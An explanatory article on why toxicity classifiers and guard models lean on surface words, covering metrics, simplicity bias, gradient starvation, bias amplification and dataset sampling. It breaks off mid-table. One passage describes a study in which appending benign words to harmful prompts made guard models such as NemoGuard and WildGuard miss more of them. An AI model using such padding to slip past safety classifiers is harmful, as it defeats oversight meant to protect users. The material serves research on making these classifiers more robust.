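# Why harm classifiers rely on surface words and miss subtle harmful text

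## What harm classifiers do and how they go wrong

A harm classifier is a program that scores text for toxicity, hate speech or another kind of harm. Newspapers and social networks use harm classifiers to moderate what people post. AI developers use them to filter the text they train language models on, and chatbot operators use them to screen what users type and what the chatbot answers. Much of this work involves too much text for people to read. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) puts the peak load of Perspective API, a free scoring service, at 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, built the service and will close it at the end of 2026.

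Many harm classifiers react to particular words more than to what a sentence means, so they flag harmless text and miss harmful text. In Jigsaw's own early tests, its Perspective classifier scored "I am a gay man" as toxic purely because the sentence names an identity. "Cheese is made by french people who smell" insults a whole nation without a slur or a swear word. It comes from a set of 3,000 hand-written test sentences in which the toxic ones contain almost no profanity. None of the classifiers that *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) tested on that set was good at catching such subtle toxicity.

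### From a text to a score to a decision

Most harm classifiers return a score, usually between 0 and 1, and someone must choose a threshold above which a text counts as harmful. With a threshold of 0.7, the system flags a comment that scores 0.72 and passes one that scores 0.68.

A classifier's score is easy to misread. OpenAI describes the scores from its moderation service as the model's confidence that a text belongs in a category such as violence or hate. Hartmann and colleagues explain that Jigsaw normalised Perspective scores against a collection of comments that was half toxic and half not, a mixture unlike any real comment section. A Perspective score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of readers would object, or that the comment is fairly severe. Researchers still used cut-offs such as 0.7 to label comments as toxic or not, often without reporting the cut-off.

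Flagging a text is separate from deciding what to do with it. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and different software that determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a human reviewer. OpenAI advises developers to use its classifier's scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic block. It also warns that a chatbot's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful content.

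Filtering training text works more bluntly, because nobody reviews the individual decisions. For the open language model Apertus, the developers trained a toxicity classifier for each of nine languages, used it to score web documents and removed the highest-scoring 5% in each language (*Apertus*, 2025). This kind of cut-off removes the same share of documents whether the web pages in a language are mostly clean or mostly toxic. Nobody can appeal a removal, and the model learns nothing from the removed text.

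### Word lists, trained classifiers and guard models

The simplest design is a word list. When Google researchers built C4, a large collection of web text for training language models, they dropped every document that contained any word from a blocklist. The list included "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs, and according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), it began as a way to keep embarrassing words out of a search engine's autocompletions. Such a rule removes sex education pages along with pornography.

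To train a text classifier, people label thousands of example texts as harmful or harmless, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its scores match the labels. Nobody specifies which words should matter. Perspective and HateBERT both work this way. HateBERT is a version of Google's language model BERT that researchers trained further on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse.

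Both designs are commonly used to prepare training text. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models. They found rule-based filters, such as word lists, in the reports on T5, Falcon and Gemma, and toxicity classifiers in those on Qwen, OLMo and Gemma. They found no mention of a filtering strategy for ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude.

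Guard models are the newer design and now dominate the screening of chatbots. A guard model is a harm classifier, usually built from a language model, that checks a chatbot's prompts or responses. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one from Meta. The model receives one instruction containing a numbered list of forbidden categories, a request to assess either the user or the chatbot, the conversation itself and the required answer format. It then generates the word "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it adds codes for the violated categories. The score is the probability the model gives to that first word.

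Inan and colleagues built the tool because existing moderation services each enforced a fixed policy and did not distinguish the user's messages from the chatbot's. In their example, a user asks a safe question about how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo, which falls under criminal planning.

Later guard models from Google, IBM, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI follow the same template, according to *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026). Alibaba's version can also return a third verdict, "controversial", which the instructions in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reserve for responses that are not openly harmful but could become risky or offensive depending on context or audience. Stepanov and Smechov object that the template requires at least one extra run of a large model for every message. They have an interest in making this objection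 because their own product is a smaller trained classifier, but the extra computation is real and helps explain why the older designs are still used.

### Counting the errors

A classifier can err by flagging harmless text or by passing harmful text, and the standard measures are all based on counts of these two errors. Suppose a site receives 10,000 posts, of which 300, or 3%, are harmful. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) gives 3% as the upper limit for Twitter. The other numbers in this example are invented.

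| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Harmless posts | 485 | 9,215 | 9,700 |
| All posts | 725 | 9,275 | 10,000 |

The false negative rate is the share of harmful posts that the classifier misses, here 60 of 300, or 20%. Recall is the share that it catches, here 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags, here 485 of 9,700, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 240 of 725, or about 33%. Harmless posts are so much more numerous that a classifier can wrongly flag only one in twenty of them and still be wrong about two flags in three. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. The classifier in the table labels 94.6% of posts correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would get 97% right.

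F1 combines precision and recall in a single number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 for the table is 0.47. F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low, and it changes with the threshold. AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, so it does not depend on any one threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A high AUC does not mean that the threshold in use is a sensible one.

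Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and a small change in one error rate can come with a large change in the other. *ExpGuard* (2026) tested one version of Nvidia's guard model Aegis on prompts about finance, medicine and law. The model caught 43.5% of the harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 1%, and 75.4% at a rate of 5%.

Because harmful messages are rare, even the better current systems can flag more harmless messages than harmful ones. Among the 18 guard models in *TRACE* (2026), PolyGuard-8B was one of the more balanced on prompts, with a false negative rate of 9.58% and a false positive rate of 9.11%. If 3% of messages were harmful, more than three-quarters of its flags would be wrong at those rates. Ordinary messages are probably easier to classify than benchmark prompts, so the real share of wrong flags may well be lower.

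All these measures also assume that the human labels are right. In its error analysis, *GLiGuard* (2026) attributes a substantial share of its guard model's apparent mistakes to ambiguous or doubtful labels. This calls for some caution because the developers were assessing their own model, but disagreement over labels is common in this field. The paper also acknowledges a real error, in which the model sometimes confuses mentioning a sensitive subject with endorsing harm.

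### Toxicity, hate speech and implicit harm

Part of the disagreement is about what the classifier should detect. In Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Hate speech depends on the target, because it attacks a protected group or a person for belonging to one. OpenAI, for example, classifies hateful content aimed at chess players as harassment and reserves the hate category for content about race, religion, disability and similar characteristics.

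Toxic speech and hate speech overlap but are not the same. An argument that an ethnic group should lose the vote is hate speech even if it is courteous, and swearing about a parking fine may be toxic without being hate speech. Researchers often use the terms loosely. Garg and colleagues use "toxic speech" as an umbrella term that includes hate speech, and Hartmann and colleagues found studies that used Perspective's toxicity score to measure hate speech without acknowledging the mismatch.

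A text can also convey harm either explicitly, through slurs, profanity or open threats, or implicitly, through stereotype, irony, metaphor or coded reference, as in the sentence about cheese. Explicit abuse is easier for a classifier to detect because the words themselves signal it. Garg and colleagues report that classifiers did better on datasets with a larger share of explicit abuse, so a good test result can partly reflect an easy test.

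### Words that accompany harm

A lexical artifact is a word or word fragment that correlates strongly with a label in a dataset, whether or not it bears on the label's meaning. In *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, Ramponi and Tonelli (2022) divide these artifacts into authentic and spurious ones. Slurs are authentic artifacts of hate speech because they plausibly help to identify it wherever it appears. Identity terms, which are words such as "Muslim" or "gay" that name social groups, are spurious artifacts. They appear often in hateful posts because hateful people write about those groups, but they don't make a post hateful.

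Ramponi and Tonelli's "authentic" words include reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility, so even these words are not conclusive evidence of hate. The spurious words cause more obvious errors. A classifier that treats them as evidence has learned a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data and fails when the correlation changes. In Ramponi and Tonelli's experiments, a BERT classifier labelled the question "what have jews done to you?" as hateful, though it reads more naturally as a challenge to an antisemite.

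Guard models still have this problem. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tests WildGuard, the Allen Institute's guard model, on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "how to kill a mosquito". WildGuard wrongly flagged 23% of them. On another set of harmless prompts, WildGuard and two other guard models were more likely to flag a prompt the more suspicious-looking words it contained. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none of that set, so the weakness seems avoidable.

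The broadest recent comparison, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), tested two word lists, two trained classifiers and three guard models on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Two annotators examined 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the word lists and trained classifiers flagged, and 91.3% of those that the guard models flagged. That is a precision of roughly 10%. Precision on ordinary web text could be quite different, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed and used only two annotators.

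Both word lists and both trained classifiers also missed an advertisement for "camgirls", one of the sentences marked for removal as sexualised commodification. All three guard models flagged it.

Stranisci and colleagues also found that two of the guard models agreed fairly well with a simple list of sexual words (Cohen's kappa was about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This suggests, but does not prove, that the guard models rely on those words. Text about sex tends to contain sexual vocabulary, so a model that responded only to meaning would also agree with the list.

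### Black boxes

In practice, calling a harm classifier a black box means that people cannot answer that question from its verdicts alone. The term covers two different situations.

Outsiders who use a commercial service see only the scores it returns for the text they send, so they can show that it scores one dialect higher than another, but not why. Hartmann and colleagues point out that for Perspective, the cause could be who labelled the training data, what instructions they received or which texts they saw, and that Jigsaw did not document these well enough for outsiders to tell. Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers, so the same comment could score differently a year later with no explanation.

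A developer who holds the weights can repeat every step of the calculation and still not find a readable reason for the verdict. Llama Guard has about seven billion weights, and none of them is labelled "slur" or "stereotype". The category code in its answer identifies the rule that a text supposedly breaks, but not which words raised the score or whether a paraphrase would get the same verdict. Of the three designs, only a word list gives a readable reason, because the matched word is the whole reason and anyone can look it up.

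## Why training favours single words over meaning

A classifier's reliance on single words must come from its training data, the training procedure or both. Small toxicity classifiers and large guard models are trained in much the same way. For each labelled text, the model produces a probability p that the text is harmful. A loss function converts p into a penalty of −log p if the label is "harmful" and −log(1 − p) if it is "harmless". The penalty is large for a confident wrong answer and close to zero for a confident right one. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the average penalty, and repeats this many thousands of times.

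The average penalty does not depend on why an answer was right. Any feature that makes the label easier to predict can lower it, whether the feature is a slur, the name of a religion or a habit of punctuation. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, put this formally for language models that developers train to reject malicious instructions hidden in prompts. Write φ(x) for a surface feature of a text x, such as the presence of a certain word, and z for the text's label. The mutual information I(φ(x); z) measures how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the label. Their condition is

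I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent(x); z)

A model can learn a shortcut when a surface feature is nearly as informative about the label as the text's intent and much easier to compute. The feature does not need to be more informative than the intent, although if it were, the model could minimise its training loss by relying on the feature and ignoring the intent. If annotators label texts by intent alone, no surface feature can be more informative than the intent.

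### One cue word in 10,000 comments

An invented example shows how well a single word can predict whether a comment is harmful. Of 10,000 training comments, 1,000 are harmful. A particular cue word appears in 900 of the harmful comments and 90 of the 9,000 harmless ones.

| | Contains the word | Lacks the word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |

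A classifier that flags every comment containing the word, and no others, labels 9,810 of the 10,000 comments correctly, an accuracy of 98.1%. Its recall is 90% and its precision 91%. It misses all 100 subtle harmful comments, but catching them all would raise its accuracy by only one percentage point.

A classifier that uses only the overall rate of harmful comments, 10%, scores every comment 0.1, and its average loss is 0.325 (using natural logarithms). A classifier that also uses the word scores comments 0.909 if they contain it and 0.011 if they don't, which cuts the average loss by almost three-quarters, to 0.085.

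This classifier's recall falls to 50% on a forum where half of the harmful comments are subtle. Accuracy falls only to 94.1% if everything else stays the same, so anyone watching accuracy might not worry. A test set from the original source would not reveal the drop in recall, because the word still appears in 90% of the harmful comments there. Lowering the threshold would not help either, because every comment without the word scores 0.011, and any threshold low enough to catch the subtle comments flags all 10,000.

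Real classifiers see thousands of words and their order, and they catch some subtle harm. The 100 missed comments in the example account for more than half of the remaining loss, so learning from them would still reduce it. The example doesn't explain why training might fail to do so, but two lines of theory address this.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to settle on simple rules when more complex ones would also fit. To make this idea testable, *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature alone. The simplest features need only one piece to separate two classes, while a feature along which the classes alternate in five bands needs four.

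The researchers built datasets with 50 features, each of which predicted the label perfectly by itself. One feature could separate the classes with a single cut, while the other 49 each needed four. The researchers trained several kinds of network, then scrambled features across the test examples to see which ones the networks relied on. Accuracy fell to chance when they scrambled the simple feature, but did not change when they scrambled all 49 others. The result was the same with 249 complex features and one simple one.

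In a further test, the simple feature predicted the correct label only 95% of the time, while each complex feature predicted it every time. The networks still relied on the simple feature and got about 95% of test examples right. When Shah and colleagues removed that feature and trained again on the same number of examples, the networks reached 100%. They had enough data and capacity to learn the complex features, but the simple one had kept them from doing so.

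The same thing happened with images that each showed a handwritten digit above a photograph, always a zero above a car or a one above a truck. Four standard networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

The same plausibly holds for text, though this is a further inference. The presence of a word is about as simple as a feature can be, since one weight on one input captures it, whereas meaning depends on how words combine. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a small example in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. No single word predicts the label, but the two words in each phrase together determine it. Logicians call this pattern exclusive or (XOR).

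*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a dataset in which an XOR pattern determines the label and a single spurious feature usually agrees with that label. The paper proves that a small network learns the spurious feature first, exponentially fast, and that this suppresses learning of the XOR pattern. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the spurious feature agrees with the label and 0% where it disagrees. This happens even with an amount of data that would be enough to learn the XOR pattern if the spurious feature were absent. The proof requires the correlation to be nearly perfect, with the share of disagreeing examples shrinking towards zero.

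Most of this evidence comes from artificial datasets. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier researchers used constructed datasets because nobody had a general definition of a "feature". There is less evidence for language models. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) reports theoretical results confirming simplicity bias in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. It lists memorised words and phrases among the features that can predict a text, along with syntactic templates, style and topic.

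A preference for simple rules is also often useful. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes it as generally good for performance on new data, and found that image models with a stronger preference did better on some out-of-distribution tests. It causes trouble in harm detection when the simple feature is a single word, because harm can depend on the meaning of the whole text.

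### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation is a mechanism that helps explain simplicity bias. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which showed that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

In the worked example, each comment's influence on the classifier's score is proportional to the gap between its label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and its current score. At first every comment scores 0.1, so each harmful comment has a gap of 0.9. Once the classifier has learned the cue word, the 900 harmful comments that contain it score 0.909, and their gap is only 0.091. Many of these comments also contain stereotypes, threats or mockery that the classifier could have learned to recognise, but they now have about a tenth of their former influence. The classifier must learn these patterns mostly from the 100 subtle comments, which probably differ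 a good deal from one another.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave this a formal definition. Let s₁ and s₂ be the strengths of two features in the training data, with the first stronger, and let z₂* be the trained network's response to the second. They proved that

dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0

Making the strong feature stronger makes the network respond less to the weak one, even though the weak one is as informative as before. Pezeshki and colleagues prove this for two classes and two coupled features, in very wide networks that behave almost linearly. In a small demonstration, they moved the points of a two-class dataset just enough for a straight line to separate the classes, and the network then used only the horizontal axis. Longer training, a different optimiser and the usual methods against overfitting did not change this. They add that starvation can help when the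 dominant feature is equally reliable in the training data and in use, because the network then avoids fitting noise.

Starvation may be temporary. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) tracked a small transformer as it learned synthetic program code. The training signal for variable names was low at first, even though the model was still making large errors on them, then rose suddenly late in training. Reliance on a cue word may also weaken if the word has exceptions. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues that once a model has fully learned a shortcut, the examples that fit it contribute little, so the exceptions supply a growing share of the training signal. In capable models, this can overcome the simplicity bias.

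LaBonte and Muthukumar's results fit both accounts. When the spurious feature correlates almost perfectly with the label, the network relies on it rather than the XOR pattern. When a fixed share of examples are exceptions, they found preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the XOR pattern as well, though it never unlearns the spurious feature. Harm datasets are closer to the second case. In the worked example, word and label disagree in 190 comments, or 1.9%. The theory therefore predicts that classifiers learn words first, and meaning later if the exceptions are numerous enough and training lasts long enough.

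### How much data it takes to learn more than the word

The number of exceptions needed depends on how hard the alternative is to learn. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the data. The total length for a rule p is

L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed to correct its predictions for each example, and N is the number of examples. A complex rule replaces a simple one when

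N > (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex)

In the worked example, correcting the word rule's errors takes 0.123 bits per comment. A perfect rule would therefore save at most about 1,230 bits, or roughly 150 bytes, over the whole dataset. Nobody could describe irony, stereotype and coded reference from scratch in 150 bytes, so on this account the classifier keeps using the word rule.

Marty and colleagues note that how many bits a learner needs to express a rule depends on what it already knows. A pretrained language model may need only a few extra bits to express "insults a group by stereotype", which is a reason to expect guard models built from large language models to depend less on single words than classifiers trained from scratch. The theory has so far been tested only on images of coloured digits, where networks switched between features as it predicted. It also predicts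 that with even more data a learner may adopt complicated cues specific to its sources, so a larger dataset is not always safer.

But pretraining does not remove the problem. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained only a final classifier on top of several fixed image representations, most of them from pretrained networks. They overlaid each photograph with a texture and varied how often the texture matched the object in training. They then tested on images where texture and object conflicted. The classifiers named the right object in 56.9% of these images when the training textures had matched at chance level, 44.9% when they had matched 75% of the time, and 11.4% when they had always matched.

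The researchers also trained whole networks from scratch, first on images where texture was an unreliable cue and then on images where it was perfectly reliable. One pass through the second dataset cut accuracy on conflicting images from 30.5% to 4.7%. If text behaves similarly, fine-tuning a good language model on harm data with a very reliable cue word could undo much of the benefit of its earlier training.

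### Bias amplification

A classifier can also exaggerate the link between a word and a label. Bias amplification means that a model's predictions show a stronger link between a feature and a label than its training data does. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced a measure of it for models that describe images. Let c(o, g) be the number of times an output o, such as "cooking", occurs with a group g, such as women. The bias score is

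b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

where the sum runs over all the groups. Women were the cooks in 66% of the training images of cooking and in 84% of the model's predictions, an amplification of 0.18. To summarise a whole model, Zhao and colleagues compute

(1/|O|) Σ [b̃(o, g) − b\*(o, g)]

Here b\* is the score in the training data, b̃ is the score in the predictions and |O| is the number of outputs. The sum covers only pairs already favoured in the training data, those with b\* above 1 divided by the number of groups. Mean amplification for the activity-recognition model was 0.05, and 45.75% of the verbs showed amplification.

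A decision threshold alone can make a classifier overstate the link between a word and harm. Suppose 1,000 comments name a certain group and 700 of them are harmful. A classifier that sees only the name can do no better than score each comment 0.7. To make the fewest errors when it turns scores into decisions, it has to flag all 1,000, which gives 300 errors. Flagging none would give 700, and flagging a random 70% to match the true rate would give 420 on average. The classifier therefore labels every comment harmful when only 70% are, even though its score of 0.7 was accurate.

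Suppose another 1,000 comments name a second group, and 300 of them are harmful. The classifier flags none of the 1,000. The first group's share of harmful comments is then 0.7 in the data and 1.0 in the predictions, an amplification of 0.3 by Zhao and colleagues' measure. This result depends on the threshold as well as the model. With a cut-off of 0.8, the same scores would flag no comments.

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, showed that this measure mixes different kinds of amplification and ignores how common each group is. If nine comments in ten name the first group, that group will account for most of the harmful comments even when its name has no link to harm. Their replacement compares, for each group, how often the model predicts a label with how often the label occurs. For the first group here, the difference is 1.0 − 0.7, again 0.3.

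*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) defines bias amplification as the average of h(x) − y, the predicted label minus the true one, and separates the part developers can avoid from the part they can't. When the features are weaker evidence about the label than its overall frequency is, even the best possible classifier over-predicts the common label, and any correction makes it less accurate. This is true of the 1,000 flagged comments, where a developer could reduce amplification without losing accuracy only by giving the classifier more information than the name.

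The avoidable part of the bias comes from weak features. Leino and colleagues generated data with equally common classes, a strong feature for each class and many weak features that all pointed to the same class. Simple classifiers trained by gradient descent gave the weak features too much weight, so they predicted that class too often. The effect shrank as the training set grew, and removing selected weak features reduced the bias without harming accuracy. In harm data, the weak features would be dozens of words that are each slightly more common in harmful comments. A comment with enough of these words could be flagged as harmful even if none of them looked alarming in isolation.

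The most systematic evidence on when bias amplification grows or shrinks comes from Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues' *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022). They inverted the colours of some images to create two artificial groups and controlled how strongly group and label were linked. Amplification was absent when the two were unrelated and generally grew as the link strengthened, until the link was almost perfect and there was little left to exaggerate.

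Amplification was lowest in models of intermediate capacity and higher in both smaller and larger ones. It was low for very small training sets, probably because the models had not learned the link at all, and beyond a certain point it fell as the training data increased. It was strongest early in training and declined as the models learned to recognise the objects themselves.

Hall and colleagues then varied how hard the group and the label were to recognise. The models amplified the link between the two mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the label. When the label was easier, the link was weaker in the predictions than in the data. Their experiments cover only images with two labels, but the group also seems easier to recognise than the label in harm detection. A model can tell from one word that a comment names Muslims, but it may need to understand the whole comment to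 tell that it demeans them.

### Which correlations are spurious?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that in tasks requiring an understanding of language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. This conflicts with the argument so far, which assumes that some words are legitimate evidence of harm and others are not. With two labels, they require P(label | word) to be 0.5 for every word, so that only combinations of words carry information.

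Gardner and colleagues give the example of "amazing" in film reviews. The word usually accompanies praise, but a competent reader knows it can also appear in sarcasm or after a negation, and would not judge a review by that word alone. Gardner and colleagues concede that a system built only to classify reviews accurately should use the word, but they object to treating the system's success as evidence that it understands language.

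They also explain why collecting more data doesn't help. Suppose a person draws examples from a balanced source but rejects a fraction r of those in which a given word appears with an unexpected label. Among the remaining examples, the probability of the expected label given the word is 1/(2 − r). Rejecting half the unexpected examples raises this probability from 0.5 to 0.67. A dataset ten times larger, collected in the same way, has the same imbalance.

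Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that this definition treats very different correlations alike. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" are correlated with positive reviews. In "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein proposes worrying most about words like "pizza", which predict the label even though replacing them wouldn't change it. Such correlations often fail to hold in a new setting, whereas the meaning of "amazing" is fairly stable.

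He also shows that word counts can't determine which correlations are dangerous. If writers used negation in exactly half of all positive reviews and half of all negative ones, "delicious" would have no correlation with sentiment, yet replacing it with "disgusting" would still flip the meaning of a sentence. Identifying dangerous correlations therefore takes knowledge of the subject. Ramponi and Tonelli rely on this kind of judgement when they divide lexical artifacts into authentic and spurious ones.

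Identity terms are harder to categorise than "pizza". Replacing "Muslim" with any other group's name in "my neighbour is Muslim" leaves the sentence harmless, but doing the same in an attack can change the label, because hate speech depends on the target. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features on which the label partly depends are more common in language tasks than purely irrelevant ones, and that neither Gardner and colleagues' rule nor strict invariance suits them. A hate speech classifier that ignored identity terms would make mistakes, so it has to use them, but only together with what the text says about the group.

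Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that any word can mislead a model and show that combinations of words can too. Their four example phrases are balanced for single words, meaning that each word appears equally often with both labels. But a model could still memorise the pair "very good" as positive and then misjudge "not very good". If the pairs were balanced too, each phrase would appear equally often with both labels, and the model could learn nothing from them. The same reasoning applies to longer combinations in longer texts. It is an open question whether any amount of balancing can remove all the misleading correlations and keep the useful ones.

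Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that removing every correlation is desirable. Speakers leave most of the context unstated, so a reader needs a default interpretation. This seems right for moderation, since a slur with no surrounding context is more likely to be abuse than quotation, and a classifier that didn't presume this would be of little use. They also want models to detect when the context is insufficient, and then abstain or ask. For harm classifiers, Gardner and colleagues' rule is a good standard for testing understanding, but Eisenstein's question is the better guide to which correlations need fixing.

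### Three causes of a missed text

A shortcut is one possible reason that a classifier passes a subtle harmful text. In the worked example, the absence of the cue word lowers the estimated probability of harm from 10% to 1.1%, so a missing cue word counts as evidence that the text is harmless. But the classifier may also lack the knowledge or context that a reader would need, such as the meaning of a coded phrase or the message that the text answers. Or its score may be reasonable and the threshold too high.

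The verdict "harmless" looks the same in all three cases. Three tests would tell them apart.

| Cause | Rank the text against harmless ones | Retrain without the cue words | Supply the missing background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Scores like a harmless text | Score rises | Little change |
| Missing knowledge or context | Scores like a harmless text | Little change | Score rises |
| Badly placed threshold | Scores above most harmless texts | Little change | Little change |

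The ranking test needs a separate AUC for subtle harmful texts against harmless ones, because the overall AUC can hide the problem. In the worked example, the word rule has an overall AUC of 0.945, but its AUC for the subtle comments alone is 0.495, no better than guessing. If the problem were a misplaced threshold, the AUC on the subtle texts would be high but recall would be low.

One test, adapted from Shah and colleagues' experiment, is to retrain the same model on the same comments with the cue words masked. If the model now catches the subtle harmful text it missed before, it was capable of learning to do so and the cue words had prevented it. If it still misses the text, the result is harder to interpret. The subtle cases may be too difficult for that model, or there may be too few of them. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that networks can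 do worse on groups of examples that are more complex for them, even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut.

If a tester adds a background note explaining that a phrase is an antisemitic code, the word "antisemitic" in the note could by itself raise the classifier's score. As a control, the tester should attach the same note to a harmless text and check that its score stays low.

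Retraining a classifier is expensive and impossible for outsiders, but editing the text can partly show whether it relies on a shortcut. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something that should not affect the label, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should reverse it. A classifier that relies on a shortcut fails both, because its score depends on the word rather than the meaning. Park and colleagues ran a related pair of tests on images. After training with a 75% match, their classifiers recognised 62.7% of objects with the texture removed, but only 44.9% when the texture pointed to another class. The classifiers could often recognise an object by its other features, but the misleading texture overrode them.

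Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues ran such a test on guard models in *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (2025). They took 683 harmful prompts and, leaving the harmful requests in place, appended up to 100 words typical of harmless prompts in the training data, such as "What", "How" and "can". Nvidia's NemoGuard missed about 40 of the original prompts and 135 after the additions. WildGuard missed about 5 and then 20. The threshold stayed the same throughout, so a high threshold can't explain the increase. Missing knowledge can't explain it either, because the models had caught most of these prompts before. But ordinary users wouldn't add strings of stray words like these, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to how often the models miss harmful prompts in everyday use.

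The same researchers then tried to subtract the influence of individual words from WildGuard's scores. They estimated that influence by shuffling each prompt, which destroys most of the meaning but keeps the vocabulary. With the strongest correction for words typical of harmful prompts, precision rose from 69.2% to 75.0% and recall fell from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for words typical of harmless prompts did the opposite, raising recall to 95.0% and lowering precision to 65.1%. Tasawong and colleagues attribute this trade-off to giving up a shortcut that is often right. But moving the threshold trades precision against recall in the same way, and they compared the models only at the default threshold of 0.5. To show that the correction does more than move the threshold, they would have to compare the corrected and uncorrected models at the same false positive rate.

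## How word and label become linked in the training data

Anyone who holds a training set can look for lexical artifacts without training a model. They split every text into words or word fragments, count how often each one occurs with each label, rank the results and read the top of the list. The usual measure for the ranking is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(w, y) = log [ p(w, y) / (p(w) × p(y)) ]

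Here p(w, y) is the share of texts that contain the word w and carry the label y, p(w) is the share that contain the word, and p(y) is the share that carry the label. The PMI is zero if the word and the label are unrelated. In the earlier example of 10,000 comments, 990 contained the cue word, 1,000 were harmful and 900 were both. The PMI is therefore ln(0.09 / (0.099 × 0.1)), or about 2.2, so a comment with the cue word is about nine times as likely to be harmful as the average comment.

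PMI favours rare words. A word that occurs in only nine comments, all of them harmful, scores 2.3, which is higher than the cue word, even though a classifier would gain almost nothing by learning it. Local mutual information (LMI), which Tasawong and colleagues used to find the keywords in their tests of guard models, corrects for this by multiplying by frequency:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log [ p(y | w) / p(y) ]

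The logarithm equals the PMI. The cue word now scores 0.199 and the rare word 0.002. The LMI values for all four cells of the example's table (word present or absent, comment harmful or harmless) add up to 0.240, which is exactly how much the average loss fell when the classifier learned the word, from 0.325 to 0.085. Ranking words by LMI therefore roughly ranks them by how much learning each one would reduce the training loss.

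Ramponi and Tonelli removed 10,911 duplicate posts from one Twitter dataset before counting, because every copy of a post adds to the score of the words in it. Some of those tweets had more than 100 copies.

### Collecting posts by keyword

Harmful posts are rare, so researchers who pay people to label posts look for ways to collect more of them than a random sample would contain. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined six widely cited datasets and found that none was a purely random sample. The creators of three had started with a random sample and then raised the share of abuse, for example by adding posts from users whom moderators had blocked for personal attacks. The creators of the other three had searched for words or topics that tend to attract abuse.

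Wiegand and colleagues trained the same simple classifier on each dataset. The table names each dataset after its first author or host. "Explicit" is the share of abusive posts that contain a word from a list of abusive words. The last column gives the classifier's average F1 score on the other five datasets.

| Dataset | Sampling | Explicit | F1 on the same dataset | Mean F1 on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
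| Kaggle | Boosted random | 76.9% | 88.2 | 69.7 |
| Founta | Boosted random | 75.9% | 87.3 | 69.4 |
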